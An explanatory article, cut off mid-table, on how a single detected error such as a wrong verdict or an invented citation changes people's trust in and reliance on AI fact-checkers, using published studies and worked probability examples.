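# How a single detected error changes people's reliance on AI fact-checkers

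## What counts as a detected error, and what good reliance looks like

An AI fact-checker is an AI system that judges whether a claim is true. Some are built for this purpose, and others are general chatbots that people ask to check claims. Using chatbots this way is now widespread. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These systems make mistakes, and users occasionally catch one. How a user treats the system afterwards depends partly on the kind of mistake and partly on how the user interprets it.

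### How a fact-checker arrives at its answer

Suppose someone asks an AI fact-checker whether bus fares in their city doubled last year. Fares rose by a fifth, so the correct verdict is "false". *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools, lists the usual stages of automated fact-checking as detecting the claim, retrieving evidence, predicting whether the claim is true and generating an explanation. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reduces these to two components. A retriever picks the documents most relevant to the claim from a large collection, and a verifier uses those documents to label the claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information.

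For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a fact-checker much like the chatbots people already use. It ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web live. Each answer opened with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable), followed by an explanation of under 300 words. They instructed it to include at least three sources, and about 94% of its answers did.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The system can check a similar claim instead of the one it was given, such as one about train fares. Retrieval can miss the one document that settles the matter, since people on social media word their claims informally and may use few of the same words as the evidence. A chatbot that answers without searching relies on what it retained from training, which may be out of date. The verifier can have the right documents and still pick the wrong label. The language model that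 writes the explanation can include claims that appear in none of the documents.

The user sees little of this. A missing document and a misread document both show up as a wrong verdict, and the user has to guess which one caused it.

### Kinds of error

The clearest error is a wrong verdict, such as labeling the false bus-fare claim true. Answering "unverifiable" when the transport authority publishes its fares is a milder error.

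A fact-checker can also get the verdict right but a detail wrong, such as when it correctly labels the claim false but gives the wrong new fare. Readers are worse at spotting this kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a pictured scene was morally acceptable, and planted flaws in some of the reasoning. When the final judgement was wrong by the benchmark's label, 78% of readers flagged an invented detail, compared with 51% when it was right. Moral judgements of pictures are quite different from fact-checking, but readers are presumably just as tempted to stop reading once the conclusion looks right.

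A hallucinated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist. Such references look convincing because each part is plausible on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venue names attached to titles that appear in no index, author lists assembled from surnames common in the field, and titles that nearly match those of real papers.

An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not back up the statement attached to it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts incorrect scientific citations into nine categories, ranging from simple factual slips to errors, such as over-generalising a finding, that only someone who understands the source would notice. Unsupported citations can be far more common than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, which produced 5,140 checkable legal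 citations. Of these, 45.2% pointed to a real legal norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that did not exist. A reader who checked only whether each source existed would have caught about one in thirty of these bad citations.

A single answer rarely reveals the last kind of error, false certainty. A system that attaches 80% confidence to its verdicts should be wrong one time in five, so one miss doesn't prove that it is overconfident. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) simulated two AI assistants that both displayed confidence figures from 50% to 95%. One was right 71% of the time, about as often as its figures implied, and the other was right only 64% of the time. Users could tell them apart only by seeing a series of answers.

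False certainty also makes other errors harder to notice. Readers in Park and colleagues' study reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was worded with hedges and 40.5% when it was worded confidently. Users can become overconfident too. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer became 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy doubled or nearly tripled.

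### From the error to the next claim

A detected error is a mistake by the system that the user notices or hears about from someone else. A mistake can change the user's behaviour through several steps, and the process can stop at any of them. The user learns of the mistake, explains it to themselves, revises their view of the system, and then handles the next claim differently.

People often miss errors. Park and colleagues' readers flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of the cases where the researchers had removed a necessary step. People who flagged a flaw rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on a seven-point scale. People who missed one rated it 3.12, almost the same as readers of flawless reasoning (3.23). The researchers did not control who noticed, so some of that gap may come from sceptical people looking harder. What the system displays also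 affects how many errors people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify details that an AI system had extracted from news articles, and about 30% of the details were wrong. Those who received an AI-written explanation caught fewer errors than those who received passages from the article.

The explaining step gets less attention but may matter as much. Our bus passenger clicks the link and finds an article about trains. One reader decides that the system mixed up two articles just this once. Another concludes that it is poor on local news, or that it routinely makes up its evidence, or that somebody has tuned it to protect the council. These explanations imply very different amounts of caution next time. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages hinting that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party reduced its success in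 correcting beliefs by 28%. This evidence is indirect, because those users had been given a reason to suspect an error but had not caught one.

Srinivasan and Thomason measured the later steps. Their participants worked through 30 problems. On each one, they made a decision, saw the AI's advice, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Trust after one problem was correlated with how they used the AI's advice on the next. Medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. But the screen showed participants every error, so the study didn't test whether they would notice errors themselves.

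Other studies record changes in trust but not what people did afterwards. For example, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed people about errors they had met in everyday use and how those errors affected their trust. Most studies cover only one or two of the steps between an error and a change in reliance, so the full sequence has to be pieced together from different people doing different tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that most score each decision separately, so how reliance develops over time is under-explored. Experiments that tell participants about the error probably overstate the effect of errors in ordinary use, where many go unnoticed.

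### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system will help them when they cannot be sure of the answer themselves. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, such as following a verdict, betting on it or coming back with another claim. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

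Common measures of reliance track how far people move towards the AI's advice. The "switch fraction", for instance, is the share of disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. A high switch fraction is desirable only if the advice was right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong verdicts, and underreliance means rejecting right ones.

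Take a user who checks 20 claims, each either true or false, with a fact-checker that gets 16 of them right.

| | User follows the verdict | User does not follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Verdict wrong | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the user followed, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The underreliance rate is the share of right verdicts that the user rejected, here 4 of 16, or 25%.

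The user followed 15 verdicts in all, or 75%, and the system was right 80% of the time. If the user also expected the system to be right about 75% of the time, their user calibration (the match between how often they expect it to be right and how often it is) was nearly perfect. Yet they followed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, so they could not tell them apart. User calibration is about the average, so it can be good even when the user doesn't rely on the system appropriately in individual cases.

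Suppose the user then catches an error and becomes warier of every verdict, so that over the next 20 claims they follow 8 of the 16 right verdicts and 2 of the 4 wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 75% to 50%, but underreliance doubles to 50%, and the user gets 10 answers right instead of 13. If they instead start opening the sources, they might follow 12 right verdicts and only 1 wrong one, and get 15 answers right. A study that reported only overreliance would record an improvement in both cases. Thirteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report an overreliance rate and eight an underreliance rate, though some of the others measure the same behaviour under different names.

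Such figures are also hard to compare because many experiments, including Srinivasan and Thomason's, count only the cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, on the reasoning that following an AI you already agree with is hardly reliance. Suppose the user in the table had privately reached the same answer on 9 of the 12 right verdicts they followed and on 2 of the 3 wrong ones. Then underreliance is 4 out of 7, or 57%, and overreliance is 1 out of 2, or 50%. Counted this way, the same user with the same answers goes from mostly overrelying to slightly underrelying.

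Low overreliance doesn't guarantee good results. Someone who followed all 20 verdicts would score 100% on overreliance but get 16 answers right, three more than the user in the table.

### When a right verdict looks like a mistake

The user in the table rejected five verdicts, four of which were right, but may think all five were mistakes. A perceived error is a correct verdict that a user takes for a wrong one, typically because it contradicts something they already believe. It can lead to the same loss of trust as a real error, through the same steps. Perceived errors also explain how the user could guess the system's accuracy at 75% and be nearly right. They counted some correct verdicts as errors and missed some real errors, so the two miscounts roughly offset each other.

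In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, showing them a model's prediction after their own first guess. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel sure about. Three versions of the model matched the majority's view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but each version's real accuracy was 70%. Participants were not told which predictions were right. Those who saw more agreement judged the model more accurate. On ten later cases, identical for everyone, they also followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

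Disagreeing with a conclusion can also affect how people judge the reasoning behind it. Park and colleagues showed readers reasoning that the researchers had checked and found free of errors. Of these readers, 4% reported an error when the final judgement matched the benchmark's label, and 27% did when it did not. Some of the reports in the second group are reasonable, since the judgement was wrong according to the benchmark.

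Perceived errors should be most common where popular belief is mistaken, which is also where a fact-checker can help most. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of people answer correctly. Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers 67.2% of the time. The researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, so this greater agreement with wrong answers would not hold for claims in general.

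A user who clicks a dead link in an AI's citation cannot tell from the error message whether the page ever existed, so they may perceive an AI error where there was none. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links that AI systems had cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as hallucinated if the archive held no copy from any date, and as a real page that had gone offline if it held one. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 65% of the dead links had once been real pages, compared with none for four of OpenAI's search-equipped models.

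People sometimes change their own minds when an AI contradicts them, rather than blaming the system. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with an AI assistant, people often switched to the AI's diagnosis when it contradicted their own. Their initial confidence probably matters, and so does any outside evidence of the system's record. When Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 new people and told them how accurate the model had been over the first 20 cases, reliance depended on that figure, and agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. People who ask a chatbot about a news story seldom have such a figure.

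## How much one error should change a reasonable user's reliance

People who lack a published accuracy figure for a fact-checker have to estimate its accuracy from their own experience. A detected error should lower that estimate. Elementary probability gives a rough benchmark for how far the estimate should fall and when the fall should change what the user does. Without that benchmark, nobody can say whether a user's reaction is excessive.

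### How far the estimate should fall

Researchers who model trust often represent a user's estimate of a system's accuracy as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible accuracies from 0 to 1 that is higher over the ones the user finds more plausible. Two parameters, a and b, set the curve's shape, and its average is a / (a + b). *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey, interprets a and b as the numbers of successful and unsuccessful interactions that a person expects beforehand. The estimate is updated by adding 1 to a for each right verdict and 1 to b for each wrong one.

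If a user's experience with an AI fact-checker amounts to 18 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones, their estimate of its accuracy is Beta(18, 2), which has an average of 18/20, or 0.90. Catching another error changes the estimate to Beta(18, 3) and lowers the average to 18/21, or about 0.86.

A newcomer to the same system might have heard from friends that it is right about nine times in ten but have barely tried it, so their estimate is Beta(1.8, 0.2). The average is again 0.90, but it rests on the equivalent of two verdicts instead of 20. One error lowers the average to 1.8/3, or 0.60.

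The newcomer's sharp drop in trust follows from the same rule and is not panic. Before the error, the newcomer's curve gave a 46% chance that the system was right more than 99% of the time. Afterwards that chance is under 1%. The experienced user had already seen two mistakes and so did not expect accuracy that high. In general, if an estimate of p rests on n verdicts' worth of experience, one error lowers it by p / (n + 1). Whether a drop in trust is excessive therefore depends on how much experience the person had.

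The starting figure of 90% is an illustration, but it is not far from current performance. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a given document. The latest models from four leading American developers hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. Fact-checking is usually harder because the system also has to find the document.

People's trust does seem to move in roughly this way. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a beta model to the trust that 39 people reported after each of 100 trials supervising four simulated drones, which searched for threats and sometimes made mistakes. The model's predictions were off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It fit poorly for some people whose trust swung up and down and for four who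 reported almost no trust throughout. Because Guo and Yang fitted the parameters to each person, even someone whose trust closely followed a beta curve may have reacted too strongly.

### Why recovery takes so long

Suppose the estimate was p = a / (a + b) before the error, and k right verdicts follow it. The estimate is now (a + k) / (a + b + 1 + k). Setting this equal to p and multiplying out gives a + k = p(a + b) + p + pk. Since p(a + b) is just a, this reduces to k = p + pk, and so

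k = p / (1 − p).

After one error, a user who thought the system was right 80% of the time needs 4 right verdicts to return to that estimate. A user who started at 90% needs 9, and one who started at 99% needs 99. A system that is right 90% of the time produces 9 right verdicts for each wrong one, so after 9 right verdicts the error fits that rate. The number doesn't depend on how much earlier experience the user had, so the newcomer whose estimate fell to 0.60 also needs 9 (10.8/12 = 0.90).

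If a user estimates a fact-checker's accuracy at 90%, one error therefore moves that estimate nine times as far as one correct verdict. Guo and Yang list the finding that bad experiences influence trust more than good ones as one of three established findings about trust in automation. Some of that imbalance is reasonable, and would appear even in someone who counted successes and failures equally.

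Guo and Yang's model gives successes and failures separate weights, and for most participants the fitted weight for a failure was larger. Someone with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, for example, would need about 23 right verdicts after one error to get back to 90% trust, instead of the 9 needed with equal weights. However many verdicts they saw, their trust in a system that was right 90% of the time would settle at about 78%. By the equal-weight benchmark, it is reasonable to need nine right verdicts to recover, but not to need 23 or to level off permanently below the system's real record.

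### When to stop following the verdicts

A user who trusts an AI fact-checker less after an error may still have good reason to rely on it just as much. When a claim is either true or false and the user disagrees with the system's verdict, exactly one of them is right. The user does best to follow the verdict as long as the system's expected accuracy is higher than their own. This holds even if both tend to get the same claims wrong. The claims they both get right add equally to each one's accuracy, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right in more of their disagreements.

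If the experienced user is right 65% of the time unaided, they should keep following the verdicts after the error, because their estimate of the system's accuracy has only fallen from 0.90 to 0.86. If the user's mistakes are independent of the system's, the verdict is right in about 83% of their disagreements before the error and 76% after it. If they went back to their own judgement, they would get about 21 fewer answers right in every 100. They would have to see eight wrong verdicts in a row before the estimate fell below 0.65.

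By the same rule, the newcomer, whose estimate is now 0.60, should instead keep their own answers for now. But they should keep asking the fact-checker and checking its verdicts, because they have so little experience that they learn a lot from each one. One correct verdict would raise their estimate to 0.70.

An unaided accuracy of 65% is realistic for some tasks. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, laypeople answering two-option science questions were right 67% of the time without help, compared with 71% for the better of the two simulated assistants. The doctors scored 74% on their diagnoses, so without other information they should have kept their own. But the assistant's confidence figures were accurate in the doctors' task, so they could have followed its high-confidence answers and ignored the rest.

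The rule also exposes a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges decisions by their outcomes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the user with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines the appropriate level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which that decision-maker would choose the AI's answer. By this standard, someone who follows a wrong verdict from a system that is right 86% of the time has made a good decision, although the usual definition counts it as overreliance.

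Their framework then divides the user's shortfall in payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A user who catches an error and becomes warier of everything mostly changes how often they follow the system. If they were already following it about as often as they should, this only adds to their reliance loss. A user who instead starts opening the sources can reduce their discrimination loss.

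### Why an invented source is worse news than a wrong verdict

An error may also be a clue to how the system works, and some errors are much stronger clues than others. Counting errors misses this difference because it treats them all alike. The next example uses invented numbers to show how much the difference can matter.

Suppose a user is not sure whether a fact-checker looks up its sources or writes them from memory. They think there is a 90% chance that it looks them up, in which case its verdicts are right 95% of the time and 0.1% of its citations are hallucinated. They think there is a 10% chance that it writes them from memory, in which case its verdicts are right 80% of the time and 20% of its citations are hallucinated. The expected accuracy of its verdicts is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 93.5%.

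Suppose the user catches a wrong verdict. A system that works from memory is four times as likely to give one as a system that looks things up (20% against 5%). By Bayes' rule, the chance that this system looks things up falls from 90% to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.020), about 69%, and its expected accuracy falls to about 90%.

Suppose instead that the verdict is right but the user finds that a citation doesn't exist. This is 200 times as likely from a system that works from memory as from one that looks things up. The chance that the system looks things up falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.020), about 4%, and the expected accuracy falls to about 81%. The user should now trust the verdicts less than they would have after seeing a wrong one. If they check the verdict and one citation in each later answer, it takes 4 flawless answers for the expected accuracy to get back to 93.5% after a wrong verdict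 and 14 after a hallucinated citation.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) states the same idea more generally. A person compares the account they were given of how their information is produced with an alternative account, and they trust the given account less when the alternative better explains something they observe.

How much better the alternative explains a hallucinated citation depends on the assumed 0.1% rate, which looks far too low for many systems. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the web links cited by ten search-equipped models and research agents were hallucinated. The rate for citations produced from memory is also uncertain. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references without requiring them to search, checked 69,557 of the results against three databases, and classed between 11.4% and 56.8% as hallucinated,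 depending on the model. With such figures, the example gives the following results.

| Citations hallucinated when the system looks sources up | Citations hallucinated when it works from memory | Expected accuracy after one hallucinated citation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 81% |
| 0.4% | 20% | 82% |
| 3% | 20% | 89% |
| 3% | 57% | 85% |
| 13% | 20% | 93% |

If reliable systems hallucinate citations 3% of the time and unreliable ones 20%, a hallucinated citation is little stronger evidence of unreliability than a wrong verdict. If the rates are 13% and 20%, it is almost no evidence, since both kinds of system produce one fairly often. The 0.4% row is the best result Rao and colleagues got after giving models a tool for checking their own links. So an invented source is the strongest evidence of unreliability when it comes from a system with safeguards that normally prevent them. The table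 is rough, because Rao and colleagues counted web links and Naser counted academic references, and neither tested fact-checkers.

Some evidence suggests that an invented source is a sign that the model was writing from memory. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that models released in 2026 and run without internet access cited far more than their predecessors, and users would see more fabricated references per answer. It proposes that training with search tools teaches a model to cite sources routinely, and that the model keeps doing so when it has no search tool. Rao and colleagues similarly suspect that the four OpenAI models' dead links, which had never been real pages, did not come from the search results, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

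AI fact-checkers can also give inaccurate verdicts when they look things up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on thousands of political claims, which they checked from memory, with web search or with evidence selected for them. As its title indicates, web search alone did not make them reliable.

A wrong verdict on an easy claim is more informative than one on a hard claim. For example, if a system mislabels a claim that the first search result settles, a user has more reason to think that it never searched. People do seem to reason this way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed at tasks described as easy than after it failed at hard ones. This reasoning works only if the claims that people find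 easy are also easy for the system.

People may still change their reliance by the wrong amount. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial market data. If the same is true of fact-checkers, users will overreact to one wrong verdict and underreact to an invented source from a system that should never produce one.

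### The errors nobody caught

All of these calculations assume that the user knows which verdicts were right, but mostly they don't. Suppose a user reads 100 answers, 10 of which contain errors, and notices only 2 of the errors. They will count the other 8 wrong answers as right and think the system is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

The remedy is to divide the number of errors found by the number of answers checked. If the user had picked 20 of the 100 answers at random, checked them thoroughly and found 2 errors, they would have estimated 90% accuracy. But from a sample that small, someone with no earlier opinion of the tool could say only that its true accuracy is probably between 70% and 97%.

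Which answers a user checks matters as much as how many. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of those who gave a usable answer about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know. Suppose our user checks only the five oddest answers and finds that two are wrong. Dividing correct answers by answers checked now gives an accuracy of 60%, which is far too low an estimate for the fact-checker overall, because the user looked where errors were likely. Kelley and colleagues also warn that people who wait for something suspicious will skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot.

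In principle, a user could adjust for missed errors using their catch rate. Someone who catches one error in five should count each detected error as five. But nobody knows their own catch rate, and it probably varies by subject. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that medical trainees' accuracy at spotting AI hallucinations was 55% overall and 44.2% in complex clinical cases.

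The denominator problem also changes what counts as an excessive reaction. A person who has asked a chatbot about the news every day for a year without checking an answer may feel like the user with Beta(18, 2), but their evidence is closer to the newcomer's. When they finally check one verdict and find it wrong, a steep fall in trust may be about right, because hundreds of unchecked answers gave them little evidence of the chatbot's accuracy. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they had checked at first and then stopped as they came to trust the answers, which meant they also stopped collecting evidence.

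### Where the benchmark is too simple

Errors cluster by subject, but the beta model assumes the same accuracy for every claim. Rao and colleagues found that 4.0% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from real conversations, and they were more frequent in questions about mathematics, dates and times. Errors can also cluster within a single answer, as *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found when it tested AI tools on questions about documents.

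A wrong verdict on bus fares should lower a user's estimate of the fact-checker's accuracy a good deal for local transport and less for national politics, and nine right verdicts on football results do little to raise it again. Keeping a separate estimate for each subject would account for these differences, but every user would then have few verdicts to judge by in most subjects.

People tend to generalise too freely from how an AI does on one task to how it will do on others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. In an experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), confident wrong answers to one type of question, trivia or mathematics, also lowered people's bets on the other type, by a little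 over half as much. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it, because it is good at different things than they expect.

The decision rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad and leaves out the option of checking. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who can accept an AI's recommendation or spend time or effort getting a more reliable answer. Suppose that acting on a wrong verdict would do harm L, and that checking takes effort c, measured in the same units, and always settles the matter. Checking is then worthwhile whenever (1 − p) × L is greater than c. At an expected accuracy of 0.90, the harm from a mistake must be more than 10 times the effort of checking. At 0.86, it must be more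 than about 7 times. For the experienced user, one error should mainly change this threshold. They should still follow the verdict on most everyday claims, but check the source for a few more claims, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

Finally, the model assumes that the system stays the same, a limitation Guo and Yang acknowledge in their own model. Chatbots change often, and updates can make them better or worse. In Naser's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini hallucinated 11.4% of its references, down from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini, while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 hallucinated 56.8%, up from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5. Verdicts from an older version are therefore weaker evidence about the current one, and a user can give them less weight. If the experienced user counted each old verdict as half a verdict, their estimate would be Beta(9, 1). The average would still be 0.90, but one error after the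 update would lower it to 9/11, or 0.82.

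## Experiments in which people watch an algorithm make a mistake

Researchers studied how people react to a machine's mistakes well before chatbots were used to check claims. They usually show people a system's answers next to the correct ones, then see whether people still use it. Almost none of these experiments involve fact-checking, but they are the source of the common idea that people abandon an algorithm as soon as they see it fail.

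### The forecasting experiments

The idea that people avoid algorithms partly because they have seen them err comes mostly from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They used the phrase for people's habit of avoiding algorithms that outperform the human alternative.

In the first of the five studies in "Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err" (2015), 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read information about past applicants, such as test scores, essay ratings and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own answers and the model's next to the true results. Others saw only their own results or only the model's, and a control group saw none. Everyone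 then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The other studies varied this design. In one, everyone saw both sets of results, and the researchers tested different payment rules. In two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

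The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. But in all four studies that varied whether people saw the model's results, those who saw them were less likely to bet on it. Based on the test statistics, the gap between people who saw both the model's and the human's results and people who never saw the model's was about 40 percentage points in the first study, 13 and 16 points in the airline studies, and 24 points in the study with another participant's forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model outperform the human. Even they were less willing to bet on it, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

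Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors. These results are the basis for the claim that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

The practice round lowered people's confidence in the model, but they still overestimated it, so the fall was not in itself an overreaction. In the first study, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would land within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, and people who had also seen their own guessed 37%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%. Those who saw both sets of results also overestimated themselves, guessing that their own forecasts would be close enough 32% of the time,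 when the true figure was about 14%.

On average, people who had seen the model perform still rated it as more accurate than themselves, yet most of them bet on the human. So did most of the people who were equally confident in both. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before giving up their own judgement.

These experiments are weak evidence about the effect of a single detected error, because a forecast of someone's percentile is almost never exactly right. Participants saw 10 or 15 misses of various sizes in a row, whereas someone using an AI fact-checker typically sees many verdicts that look fine and then a bad one. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, which may carry over to fact-checkers because people who ask about a claim often already have an opinion on it.

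### Why people forgive a person sooner

It is reasonable for people to lose somewhat more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after seeing each make an error. The control groups, who had seen no results, were more confident in the model than in the human, and under the counting benchmark an error lowers a high estimate more than a low one.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, proposed a further reason, that people think algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, people expect the doctor to be more careful next time. If a program does, they conclude that it is broken. Dietvorst and colleagues had already seen signs of this belief when they asked participants whether they or the model were better at learning from mistakes. Average ratings were 3.7 to 3.9, favoring the participants, on a five-point scale where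 3 meant that neither was better.

Reich and colleagues ran seven studies, publishing their plans before they collected data. First, 200 people compared algorithms with human experts at recommending medical treatment or predicting personality. Later studies presented algorithms as able to learn, either by showing a record that improved over time or by changing what the algorithm was called. The researchers concluded that highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduces people's aversion to algorithms.

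The belief that an algorithm will repeat its mistakes is partly right for AI fact-checkers. A chatbot that accepts a correction in one conversation does not normally get better at checking claims in later conversations, whether with the same user or with others. Its developer may release a better version, but the improvement would have little to do with that user's correction. People who expect a chatbot to repeat its mistake may understand the system better than people who assume it has learned from the correction.

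Whether algorithms normally do a job may also affect how people react to their mistakes. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) had 594 people read about a college that tested its admissions process with 100 applications, secretly including 30 from former students who never graduated. The screener, either a human officer or an algorithm, missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that humans normally did this job, and others read that algorithms normally did it and had been doing it for ten years. Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistake was from 1 to 6.

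When humans were the norm, participants rated the algorithm's mistake at 5.01 and the identical human mistake at 4.23. When algorithms were the norm, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap was less than half as large. Participants judged a made-up story and did not have to rely on the algorithm afterwards. But if the result holds more widely, people's extra harshness towards AI fact-checkers should fade as asking a chatbot becomes the normal way to check something.

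Other evidence suggests that people react just as harshly to mistakes made by humans. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. These mistakes put people off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot, whether they came from a model estimating quantities or a large language model solving reasoning problems. In both cases, people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the machine. Another experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found there too.

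An AI fact-checker's wrong verdict can be anywhere from obvious to undetectable. A chatbot that gets the capital of France wrong has made a blatant mistake, but if it misstates a clause in a trade agreement, few readers will notice, and those who find out may well feel that they could have made the same mistake.

### What happens on average

Even before chatbots, some studies found that people prefer an algorithm's predictions to a person's. Reich and colleagues cite Logg and colleagues (2019), among others, on this "algorithm appreciation". It is compatible with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because their control groups also preferred the model, and the aversion appeared once people saw its results.

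Recent reviews suggest that people's general dislike of AI is mild and depends on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. It also proposes that this aversion is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people, according to MIT Sloan. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not need a personal touch. Checking whether bus fares doubled seems to need no personal touch, and many users probably think AI is more capable of it than a human.

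In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou (2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

But these studies are mostly about whether people like AI in the first place. Someone can be happy to use a fact-checker and still stop using it after a mistake, so experiments that control the number of errors are more useful here.

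### One confidently wrong answer

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed a betting game to measure how many bad answers it takes to damage trust. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence in it. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether they had decided correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

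In ordinary rounds, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. It displayed a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so any answer with a confidence above 55% was right. Users quickly got good at interpreting these scores. After ten ordinary rounds, some groups saw one to nine wrong answers displayed with 70% to 100% confidence. The remaining rounds were ordinary.

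| Confidently wrong answers | Estimated change in the average bet | Average bet, rounds up to 40 | Average bet, rounds after 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
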